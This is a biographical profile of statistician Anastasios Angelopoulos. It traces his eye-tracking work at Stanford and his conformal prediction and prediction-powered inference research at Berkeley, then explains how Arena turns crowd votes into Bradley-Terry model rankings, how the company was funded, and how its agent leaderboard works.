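# Anastasios Angelopoulos: from statistical research at Berkeley to running Arena

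## Education, advisers and honours

Anastasios N. Angelopoulos is a statistician of machine learning and the chief executive of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how well they perform for users. Visitors to Arena's site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Endeavor Greece's *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, a profile from the Greek branch of a network for company founders, the rankings draw on more than 82 million votes, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek use them before and after releasing a model. The company's valuation reached $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026). Much therefore depends on whether the statistics behind the rankings are sound. Angelopoulos worked on statistics before he ran a company.

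His research concerns black-box models, which people use through their inputs and outputs without assuming anything about how they work inside. *Conformal Prediction*, a 2023 tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, gives medical diagnosis as an example of a high-risk setting where such models are now routine. A doctor who relies on one needs to know how far off its answer might be. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range they compute from data using a procedure that captures the true value a chosen share of the time, commonly 95%.

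Arena became known for ranking large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions or write code. Developers often compare them by scoring each one on a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Angelopoulos distrusts these tests. In an interview, Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, he said that a second run through the same questions is "meaningless because of overfitting", since the model may have memorised the answers.

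### Stanford and the eye tracker

Angelopoulos studied electrical engineering at Stanford from 2016 to 2019, earning his Bachelor of Science with distinction in three years. He told Frontier Systems that he chose the subject for its connection to music, through signal processing, and then to medicine.

Forbes Greece names two research mentors from those years, Stephen Boyd and Gordon Wetzstein. Boyd, who works on convex optimization (the mathematics of problems in which any locally best solution is also the best overall), chaired the electrical engineering department and was Angelopoulos's official adviser. Boyd's contribution to the research is hard to trace because dblp's list of Angelopoulos's publications up to April 2024 has no joint paper by the two.

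The same list shows Wetzstein's influence. His Stanford group works on computational imaging, the joint design of cameras, displays and the software behind them. Angelopoulos's first listed paper, a 2019 paper with Wetzstein and Robert Konrad, is about virtual-reality images whose perspective shifts slightly as the wearer's eye turns. This requires the headset to track where the eye is pointing, and the next project was a faster way to do that.

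Ordinary cameras are poorly suited to eye tracking because they read out every pixel in every frame, even though little besides the pupil moves in a close-up of an eye. The power and data this required limited portable trackers to roughly 200 updates a second. In *Event-Based Near-Eye Gaze Tracking Beyond 10,000 Hz*, Angelopoulos, Martel and colleagues (2020) instead used an event camera, in which each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes by more than a set amount. The camera therefore produces almost no data while the eye is still and a great deal when it moves quickly.

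Their sensor also takes about 25 conventional frames a second. In each frame, the software finds the dark pupil and fits an ellipse to its edge. Between frames, it takes the events that land close to the last ellipse, adds them to a running least-squares fit that gives older points less and less weight, and solves again for the ellipse's five parameters. A polynomial, calibrated by having the user look at a series of known positions, then converts the centre of the pupil into a point on the screen.

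The 10,000 Hz in the title is a calculated update rate. The team counted more than 200 events per millisecond during a saccade, the quick jump of the eye from one target to another, and the fit was smoothest with about 20 events per update. That makes ten updates a millisecond, or 10,000 a second, compared with 1,000 for the EyeLink, the high-end desktop tracker they used as their standard. Angelopoulos, Martel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Event-Based Eye Tracking for AR/VR* that an ordinary camera running at 10,000 Hz would generate more data than a USB 3 connection can carry, while their prototype, small enough to mount on a pair of glasses, sent less than 12 megabits a second.

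The accuracy claim needs more caution. The team recorded 24 people looking at 121 points on a screen, but the 0.45° error they compared with the EyeLink's error of about 0.5° came from the best single subject over a similar field of view. That subject's error rose to 1.75° over a much wider field. The team could also check accuracy only when a frame arrived, because nothing recorded the eye's true position between frames. They argued indirectly that bad estimates between frames would have led to sudden corrections at the next frame, and they saw none apart from blinks. The subjects' heads rested in a fixed support. If the cameras slip on the face, the user has to calibrate again. The team did not report latency, the delay between the eye's movement and the system's response.

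Stanford offers the device for licensing, with two published patent applications and suggested uses from laser eye surgery to sports analysis. Researchers still cite it, most recently in *LiquidGazeNet* (2026), as the hybrid system that showed pupil tracking at kilohertz rates using both frames and events. Several later groups use only events.

### Berkeley under Jordan and Malik

Angelopoulos was already a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when the eye-tracking paper came out. He studied there from 2019 to 2024. He had left Stanford feeling that he lacked foundations, and told Frontier Systems that he wanted the PhD to "train my mind to be a strong fundamentals thinker". His doctorate is in electrical engineering and computer sciences, a single department at Berkeley, though HumanX's conference biography, *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, shortens this to computer science.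 His work was largely statistical, and he describes the subject as "theoretical statistics, theoretical machine learning".

One of Angelopoulos's two advisers, Michael I. Jordan, held posts in both the computer science and statistics departments and is among the people who did most to bring the two fields together. AMLD's *Michael I. Jordan*, a speaker page from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, lists his interests as machine learning, optimization and control theory, and his honours include the John von Neumann Medal of the engineering society IEEE. Jordan supplied the statistical side of Angelopoulos's training and also made the introduction that changed his career. According to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile that the investment firm Felicis published about a company it funds, Jordan put Angelopoulos in touch with Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, who were then planning the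 next steps for Chatbot Arena. On his homepage, *Michael I. Jordan*, Jordan counts himself as a co-founder of the company that grew out of the project.

Jitendra Malik works on computer vision, which aims to make machines interpret images. His papers with Angelopoulos deal with image classifiers, scientific and medical imaging, and robot control. Most of them apply conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Malik thus contributed difficult models on which to use the theory. Angelopoulos also kept his interest in medicine from Stanford. In the notice for *Beyond Conformal Prediction*, a talk he gave about two years into the doctorate, he names medical diagnostics as his motivation and expects statistical reliability to become "paramount" as computer vision spreads into such settings.

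An early paper with Jordan, *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias in the Estimation of the COVID-19 Case...* (Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues, 2020), examined the numbers governments were using in the spring of 2020 to work out how deadly COVID-19 was, and for whom. The paper defines the case fatality rate as the share of infected people who die. The usual estimate divided reported deaths by reported cases, which gave 6.9% worldwide on 18 April 2020. Dividing deaths by the number of cases with a known outcome (deaths plus recoveries) looks more careful, and it gave 20.7% on the same day. The gap arose mainly because the United States was recording so few of its recoveries.

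The simple ratio of deaths to cases can be too high or too low. Health services test severe cases more often than mild ones, so many survivors are never counted and the disease looks deadlier than it is. Deaths also come days after diagnosis, so in a growing outbreak the case count includes people who will die but haven't yet, which makes the disease look milder. The team proved that, ignoring delays, the ratio approaches the true fatality rate in large samples only if fatal and non-fatal cases are equally likely to be counted. They also warned that removing one bias can make an estimate worse if that bias was cancelling another.

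They therefore aimed to estimate a narrower quantity, the ratio between two groups' fatality rates. They adapted a method that Reich and colleagues had applied to influenza in 2012. It corrects for the delay before death and for changes in reporting over time, but assumes that reporting rates are the same in both groups. The correction reversed some rankings. England's fatality rate was higher than Italy's before the correction and lower after it, and Switzerland and Germany also changed places. In Germany, the ratio between the sexes' fatality rates fell from 1.51 to 1.14.

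The method failed when comparing Spain with South Korea, estimating that the disease was about thirty times as deadly in Spain. The team attributed this to the assumption of equal reporting, which was badly wrong for those two countries. They had no true values to check any of the comparisons against, and thought the method was safer for comparing men and women within one country than for comparing two countries. Their main advice was to gather better data, especially by tracing the contacts of infected people and testing them whether or not they had symptoms. This kind of correction cannot recover people who never entered the sample. Angelopoulos faces a similar problem at Arena, where the voters are whoever chooses to visit the site.

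### DeepMind, the postdoc and a deferred professorship

In 2024 Angelopoulos spent six months as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Arena ranks Google's models. According to Forbes Greece, he worked there on conformal prediction, measuring uncertainty, and statistical guarantees for black-box models, so the job continued his doctoral research.

He finished the PhD the same year and stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral scholar with Stoica until March 2025. He remembers the postdoc as lasting about two months, and told Frontier Systems that it was always meant as a bridge to whatever Arena would become. Stoica works on large-scale computer systems and directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. He also had experience turning a university project into a business, and had co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. Jordan and Malik had trained Angelopoulos in theory, and by his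 own account he saw little of Berkeley's entrepreneurial side until he worked on Arena with Stoica. Stoica became chairman when the platform, by then called LMArena, incorporated in April 2025, and Quinn reports that he also served as interim head of machine learning.

Angelopoulos told Quinn, "If not for this, I would have been a professor right now." He still seems to have that option, as he said in the 2026 Frontier Systems interview that he was "still sort of deferring a slot" at Stanford. Jordan's list of former students and postdocs gives his position as assistant professor at Stanford, which is consistent with his having accepted a post but not yet started it.

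### Honours

Stanford gave Angelopoulos the Frederick Emmons Terman Engineering Award for 2018–19, which goes to the top five percent of each year's engineering seniors by overall academic performance, according to Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Congratulations to Anastasios* (2019). Winners traditionally invite the school teacher who guided them most to a celebratory lunch, according to Stanford Engineering's *Frederick Emmons Terman Engineering Scholastic Award*. Angelopoulos named his high school's librarian, who had coached him in debate. He later listed a national debating championship among his distinctions.

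The talk notice from his Berkeley years lists several more honours. At the end of high school, he was named a National Merit Scholar for academic promise. At Stanford, he was elected to the honour societies Phi Beta Kappa, for the liberal arts and sciences, and Tau Beta Pi, for engineering. A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and a Berkeley Fellowship helped to pay for his doctorate. Berkeley also gave him the Leon O. Chua Award, a student prize named after the Berkeley circuit theorist.

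Angelopoulos received his most recent honour, for business, in May 2026, when a panel in San Francisco selected him for the global network of Endeavor, which supports the founders of growing companies. Endeavor Greece's profile of him simplifies Arena's history by describing it as what his research became in 2023. Chiang and other Berkeley students had already launched Chatbot Arena when Angelopoulos joined them, and his own research was then on how to attach guarantees to the predictions of black-box models.

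## Statistical research with Bates, Zrnic and Candès

Angelopoulos worked on such guarantees with the statistician Stephen Bates, then at Berkeley and now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used conformal prediction to attach a margin of error to each prediction a model makes. With Tijana Zrnic and others, they also developed prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses a model's predictions to help estimate a fact about a whole population, such as the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Bates's list, *Publications and preprints*, includes sixteen works with Angelopoulos up to 2024.

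### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Risk Control*. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and calibration data, which are labelled examples the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the preprint of their 2023 tutorial. Their first example is an image classifier that assigns a probability to each possible label.

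The user chooses an error rate, α, and scores every calibration image by subtracting the model's probability for its true label from one. A high score means the model did badly on that image. The user then sorts the n scores from low to high and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, that is the 900th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label that would score at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. These might be "fox squirrel" at 0.55 and "marmot" at 0.25.

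The new image's true label also has a score, which is still unknown. Suppose the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution does not depend on their order. Then, if no two scores tie, the unknown score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is at or below the cutoff in 900 of those ranks, so the set contains the true label with probability 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and Bates credit the theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

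This argument holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful, so much of the practical work is in making them smaller. Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan worked on this problem in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020). They tested nine classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An earlier conformal method, by Romano and colleagues, adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold. With the ResNet-152 classifier, that method reached 90% coverage, but its sets averaged 10.4 labels per image.

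The sets were large because the classifier ranks the hundreds of unlikely labels almost at random. When the true label is far down the ranking, the threshold has to rise, which enlarges the sets for other images too. The team added a penalty for each label beyond a certain rank, which cut the average set to 2.11 labels at the same coverage. With another classifier, ResNeXt-101, the average fell from 19.7 labels to 2.00. A much cruder method, which gives every image roughly the same number of top labels, came close and averaged 2.63 labels with ResNet-152. However, sets of a fixed size don't show the user which images are hard.

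### Coverage for whom?

The main objection to conformal prediction is that coverage holds only on average. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for 70% of the other patients, overall coverage is still 90%. A doctor treating someone in the smaller group would be wrong to rely on that figure.

The ImageNet results show the same problem. Under the heaviest penalty the team tried, sets of four to six labels contained the correct label only 83% of the time, while smaller sets contained it more than 90% of the time and kept average coverage on target. A light penalty held coverage between 88% and 93% for sets of every size, but those sets averaged about seven labels. The heavy penalty therefore made sets smaller partly by missing the correct label more often on hard images.

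Angelopoulos and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. Guarantees for groups are possible, though. If a hospital calibrates separately for men and for women, the theorem applies within each group. The tutorial includes such methods for groups and for classes, and in 2023 Angelopoulos, Bates and Jordan worked with Tiffany Ding and the Berkeley statistician Ryan Tibshirani on problems with many classes. But someone has to name the groups in advance and find enough calibration data for each, so a patient whose risk depends on a combination of traits that nobody considered gets only the average guarantee.

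### Other kinds of error

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the guarantee to errors other than leaving out the true label. For example, when a program marks the pixels of a medical image that show a polyp (a growth in the gut), the more natural measure of error, or loss, is the share of the polyp it leaves unmarked. Their method keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below α, provided that the loss has an upper limit and never increases as the prediction set grows.

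The program marks every pixel whose probability of being part of a polyp exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold marks more pixels and misses less of the polyp. The method picks the highest threshold that keeps the average loss within α after the user adds one imaginary image with the worst possible loss. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the program may therefore miss up to 9.91% of each polyp, on average, in the real images. The team repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, and the program missed an average of 9.87% of each polyp in new images. The target again applies only to the average, so a program that marked nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth entirely would also meet it.

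Some errors, such as the share of marked pixels that are really healthy tissue, can go up or down as the program marks more pixels. The team proved that for such errors, their method's expected loss can be close to the worst possible.

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates, Jordan, Lihua Lei and the Stanford statistician Emmanuel Candès had already found a way to handle such errors. They treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test starts from the assumption that a candidate threshold's true error rate is too high. The user calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be if that assumption were true, and keeps the threshold only if the evidence against the assumption is strong.

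Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds and a permitted chance of 10%, a threshold passes only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. When the user can say beforehand which thresholds are safest, it is better to test them in that order, each at the full 10%, and stop at the first failure.

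*Learn then Test* also gives a stronger guarantee. The user can be 90% confident that the threshold they end up with has an acceptable error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* only guarantees an acceptable error rate on average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so an unlucky draw can still produce a bad threshold. Because of the stronger guarantee, the thresholds that pass *Learn then Test* tend to be stricter than necessary.

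Angelopoulos returned to the problem on his own after becoming Arena's chief executive. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), he shows that the older guarantee depends on stability, which means that adding or removing one example barely changes the average loss. Suppose a hypothetical rule that uses both the new case and the calibration data would keep the expected loss at or below α − β. If leaving out the new case raises the expected loss by at most β, the rule that people can use in practice keeps it at or below α. The loss no longer has to shrink steadily, and the user may tune several parameters at once.

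He tried this on a classifier that may decline to answer, again with ResNet-152 and ImageNet, aiming for 90% accuracy on the images it answered. He estimated β at 0.006 by resampling 1,000 calibration images. Accuracy was just under 90% without a correction and just over 90% with one, while *Learn then Test* was much more conservative. The weak point is that he has not proved such estimates of β are reliable. Within two months, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) addressed the same problem and cited his paper.

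In the 2026 paper, Angelopoulos also returned to the question of subgroups, using COMPAS, a score that informs bail decisions in the United States. He divided the score by ten to get a predicted rate of reoffending, then used 1,000 cases from Broward County, Florida, to correct it for three racial groups and both sexes at once. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all five overlapping groups. He had first removed the rare groups, for which the theoretical bound is looser. Even with an average error near zero, many predictions about individuals could still be wrong.

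### Data that change

Coverage can also fail when new cases differ from the calibration data. In the 2020 experiments, ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78% to 67% on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of photographs. Coverage stayed at 90% because the team recalibrated on 5,000 of the new images, but the average prediction set grew from 2.11 labels to 5.69. The theorem would not have applied if they had kept the old calibration.

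When the data keep changing, as they do in an epidemic, prediction intervals need repeated recalibration. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) adapted the PID controller, a standard engineering device that corrects a machine using its current error, its accumulated error and whether the error is growing or shrinking. Here the error is the gap between how often the intervals miss and how often they should.

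The simplest part of the method widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each hit. If the target is 80% coverage, a miss widens the interval four times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width holds steady when one forecast in five misses. A second part reacts to the running total of past errors. The third part is a separate model that predicts the size of the next error, so the intervals can widen before the misses begin.

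The team tested the method on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, correcting the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, that forecast's 80% intervals missed the true number in eight weeks out of ten, while the corrected intervals missed it in three. The improvement came largely from using data from other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time and the forecasts were wrong in the same way.

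The long-run guarantee doesn't require the data to be exchangeable, or even random, but it is weak because it doesn't ensure coverage in any particular week. Intervals that were infinitely wide in four weeks out of five and empty in the fifth would have exactly 80% coverage. The method also depends on learning the true outcome each time, which a hospital may never do for patients it sends home. Researchers are still refining the method. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), for example, combines controllers of this type.

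Angelopoulos also wrote a tutorial with Bates for people who want to use conformal prediction, with short Python programs and worked examples ranging from tumours to weather forecasts. The two wrote a textbook with Rina Foygel Barber, a statistician at the University of Chicago, for people who want to extend the method. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), due from Cambridge University Press, collects proofs that had been scattered across research papers and rewrites them in a common notation. A full chapter covers what is possible and impossible when coverage has to hold for particular groups or inputs.

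### Prediction-powered inference

Scientists often want an average over many cases rather than a prediction about one. They may have few accurate measurements but many predictions from a model. Treating the predictions as measurements carries the model's biases into the answer, but ignoring them wastes information. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (*Science*, 2023), Angelopoulos, Bates, Clara Fannjiang, Jordan and Zrnic proposed a way to use both. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did what.

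To estimate an average, the method adds the model's mean prediction on the unlabelled cases to its mean error on the labelled ones, where the error is the true value minus the prediction. Suppose predictions average 0.62 on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, predictions average 0.65 and the true values average 0.60. The mean error is −0.05, so the estimate is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57.

The benefit is a narrower confidence interval. If each true value is either 0 or 1, the 100 labels alone give a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. The width of the new interval depends mostly on how much the model's errors vary, rather than how much the true values vary. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the errors and 0.45 for the predictions, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.61. A consistent bias in the model's errors does no harm, because the labelled cases reveal it.

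Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Their advance was to apply the same kind of correction to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, while treating the model as a black box.

One of their applications uses AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Biologists had used its predictions to study whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions with no fixed structure. Treating the predictions as correct greatly overstated the link and gave a confidence interval that was far too narrow. With the correction, the team needed 316 labelled data points to establish the link, compared with 799 with labels alone. The reduction was similar for spiral galaxies (189 labels instead of 449) but only about 15% in a study of gene expression (764 instead of 900).

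In these tests, the team started from fully labelled data and hid most of the labels at random. The labelled and unlabelled cases therefore came from the same population, as the basic method requires. In practice, scientists may label whatever is easiest to reach, and the error measured on those cases may differ from the error on the rest. The paper extends the method to some differences between the two populations, but not all.

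Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) set out to fix two other drawbacks of the original method in *PPI++*. John Duchi is a statistician and engineer at Stanford, where Zrnic had also moved. For some quantities, the first version had to test each point on a fine grid of possible answers, which is impractical for a regression with more than two or three variables. *PPI++* instead calculates a single best estimate and puts error bars around it. The first version could also do worse than using the labels alone when the predictions were poor.

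To prevent that, the new version multiplies the predictions' contribution by a weight, λ. In the example above, the estimate becomes 0.60 + λ(0.62 − 0.65). This is 0.60 with a weight of 0, which leaves out the predictions, and the original 0.57 with a weight of 1. The data determine the best value of λ, which rises with the correlation between predictions and true values. Here it would be about 0.98. In large samples, the intervals are never wider than those from the labels alone, though the proof does not cover very small samples.

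Zrnic and Candès removed another restriction in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The original method assumes that the model was trained on separate data. A scientist without such a model has to use some of the labels to train one. Cross-prediction uses the labels more efficiently, which gives narrower and more stable intervals.

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024), by Boyeau, Angelopoulos, Jordan and colleagues, applies the idea to testing AI models. Developers often save money by having one AI model grade another's answers, but the grader has biases. The team collects human judgements on a small sample, measures how far the AI grader's verdicts differ from them, and uses that difference to correct its verdicts on a much larger set. This works for scores such as accuracy and for pairwise comparisons like those on Arena. The result still depends on who supplies the human judgements. If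 their preferences differ from those of the model's eventual users, the correction will move the scores towards the wrong preferences.

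## From Chatbot Arena to a company

Chatbot Arena began because a group of students wanted to show that their chatbot was better than a rival's. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Wei-Lin Chiang, then a third-year doctoral student in computer systems at Berkeley, spent about four months building a chatbot called Vicuna with fellow members of the student-led research group LMSYS. They further trained Meta's language model LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Stanford students had built a similar chatbot, Alpaca, and Chiang joked to Quinn that the aim was to prove "that Berkeley is better than Stanford". The group first had one of OpenAI's models judge the chatbots' answers, but that wasn't rigorous enough, so they asked the public to judge them instead.

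*Chatbot Arena*, the launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues of 3 May 2023, reported the first week's results. Visitors had cast about 4,700 votes since 24 April on nine openly available models. Vicuna came first with a score of 1169 and Alpaca fourth with 1008, a gap that predicts Vicuna would win about 72% of contests between the two. Vicuna was the group's own model, but voters saw the models' names only after voting.

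The foundations of the research were already in place when Jordan introduced Angelopoulos to Chiang and Stoica. Angelopoulos was not one of the post's six authors, but he is the fourth of eleven on the March 2024 paper that described the platform, so he joined in the ten months between the post and the paper. He told Quinn that evaluation suited him because it is about making "statistically valid claims about model performance". He expected the work to lead only to a paper.

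Some accounts give him a larger role in the project's origin. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) says two Berkeley researchers founded LMArena in 2023, confusing the project with the company that followed two years later. Quinn opens by crediting Chiang and Angelopoulos with creating the platform, but later gives the correct order of events.

### How votes become scores

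Each vote compares two unnamed models' answers to the same request. Visitors who can't pick a winner may continue the conversation or choose "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), including Angelopoulos, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison because people would apply different standards if they had to score each answer. The team also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name.

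LMSYS first turned the votes into scores with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving but less so for a model that stays the same. In an update, *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), LMSYS announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score and fits all the votes at once.

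If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes, a lead of 100 points means about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 only to make them look like chess ratings.

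The software searches for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. It can compare two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as the models have opponents in common. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, so the scores predict that A will beat C in 76% of votes.

That prediction can be wrong, because C might be unusually good at something A does badly, and a single score per model can't capture this. Chiang and colleagues therefore calculate the margins of error with a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. If it is false, the margin surrounds the best-fitting score, which may still mispredict particular match-ups.

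The team also had to decide which models to pair. Votes are most useful when two models are close, because it takes many votes to tell which is better. In the 2024 data, GPT-4 Turbo met an earlier version of GPT-4 in 2,564 battles and won 68%. It met the much weaker Mistral 7B in only 144 and won 90%. To keep common pairings from dominating the scores, the team weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the pair's chance of being shown, so a vote on a pair that was four times as likely to appear counted a quarter as much.

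The margins of error also affect the ranks. Under the 2024 method, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lay above its own. Two models at the top with scores of 1500 ± 5 and 1494 ± 4 would both have ranked first, because their intervals overlap. According to Arena, the company began giving every model its own rank in November 2025 and moved the ties to a separate "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. The two models in this example would now rank first and second, each with a spread of 1 to 2, so a reader who looks only at the rank would see a winner that the data cannot establish.

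LMArena released the code behind its leaderboards as a free package, Arena-Rank, which anyone can use to check the calculations on the votes the company has made public.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The interval covers sampling noise, which is how much a score might have differed if similar visitors had cast another set of votes. A thousand votes between two evenly matched models leave an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points in the win rate, or roughly 22 points in the gap between their scores. Four thousand votes would halve both figures. More votes would not show whether the visitors' preferences match other people's.

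By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users on 50 models. The conversations were in 149 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges, so most votes concerned the answer to a single question.

Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of the crowd's votes with expert raters' judgements and found good agreement. This is evidence that visitors don't vote carelessly and can tell a good answer from a bad one. But the experts were judging answers to questions that visitors had chosen. Staff at a hospital or a law firm would ask different questions and might value accuracy over style.

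Voters may not be typical of the site's users. Arena reported that by June 2026 people had held more than 700 million conversations on the site and cast more than 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The ratio is low partly because many visitors chat with only one model and so have nothing to compare.

Statisticians can correct some biases once they know about them. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the votes showed two new biases, with people favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that the extra votes no longer raised the affected models' scores. Arena could make these corrections because the site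 records where each answer appeared and which company made each model, but it has no comparable record of the people who never visit.

In July 2026 Arena also began publishing provisional scores for new models before enough people had voted on them. These scores come from reward models trained on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Angelopoulos had worked on correcting such automatic graders in his research with Boyeau.

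### Incorporation and funding

After the 2024 paper came out, many of the students returned to their own research, but Chiang and Angelopoulos kept working on the site. That spring OpenAI asked them to test an unnamed model before its release, and Angelopoulos recalls that traffic then grew about tenfold. The model was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Quinn identifies it as GPT-4, but GPT-4 had been on the site since 2023.

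In September 2024 the two moved the platform from a Berkeley-backed site to its own, lmarena.ai, and renamed it LMArena. By late April 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes. Users had evaluated over 400 public models, and developers had run more than 300 tests of models they had not yet released, a practice that soon led to a dispute over fairness.

The founders incorporated LMArena in April 2025, with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman. Angelopoulos told Quinn that without a company "we would be resource-starved", unable to hire the best people or pay for evaluation on that scale, and that the platform probably wouldn't have survived.

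Some evidence supports his account of the costs. The site gave visitors free use of dozens of models, and at its launch LMSYS had relied on computing power donated by MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. His argument explains why the founders did not want to go on as a university project, but it doesn't show that a company was the only solution, since a non-profit could also have raised money.

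Investors also had reason to value the platform's record of votes. In LMArena's May 2025 announcement, Bucky Moore of the investment firm Lightspeed called it "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said that leading labs were using it to improve their products. That month the company raised $100 million in its seed round, its first large investment, at a valuation of $600 million.

LMArena introduced its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. Businesses and AI developers pay for it to learn how their models perform with the site's users, so its customers include labs whose models appear in the public rankings.

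LMArena raised $150 million in its next round at a valuation of $1.7 billion, including the new money, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. Felicis led the round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets, so the university system where the project started now owns part of the business. LMArena announced the deal on 6 January 2026 and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January.

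On 29 June Angelopoulos announced that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so Arena had not necessarily earned $100 million in a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that revenue had more than tripled since December, and that Angelopoulos acknowledged it depends on consumption and is not recurring. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, and a lab that buys many before releasing a model may buy few afterwards.

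Arena announced a further $200 million in funding on 8 October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena had now raised $450 million over three rounds. Its valuation had nearly doubled since January, while annualised revenue had grown from $30 million to more than $100 million. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of revenue than in January, though the valuation was still about 30 times annualised revenue.

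### From chatbots to agents

By then Arena was ranking models on whole tasks, such as building a website, as well as on answers to questions. In Agent Mode, which it launched on 4 June 2026, a model carries out the task with tools that include web search and a command line. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, and the agents used at least one tool in three quarters of the sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks.

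Side-by-side voting is a poor fit for this kind of work because a session can last hundreds of turns, and few people would want to supervise two agents doing the same job. Agent Mode therefore gives each user one randomly chosen model without revealing its name. The Agent Arena leaderboard scores what happens in the session.

Arena assigns models at random instead of running head-to-head contests. If every model has the same chance of getting a difficult task or an impatient user, differences in their average results should come from the models themselves. Arena calls its method causal tracing, but the basic calculation is the same as in a randomised trial. Arena takes a model's average result and subtracts the average across all models, counting each model equally. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the average was 62%, that model's effect would be +8 percentage points. Arena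 gives a 95% confidence interval with each estimate and puts more weight on recent sessions.

The first leaderboard averaged five signals:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how quickly the agent recovered from its own errors on the command line
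- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

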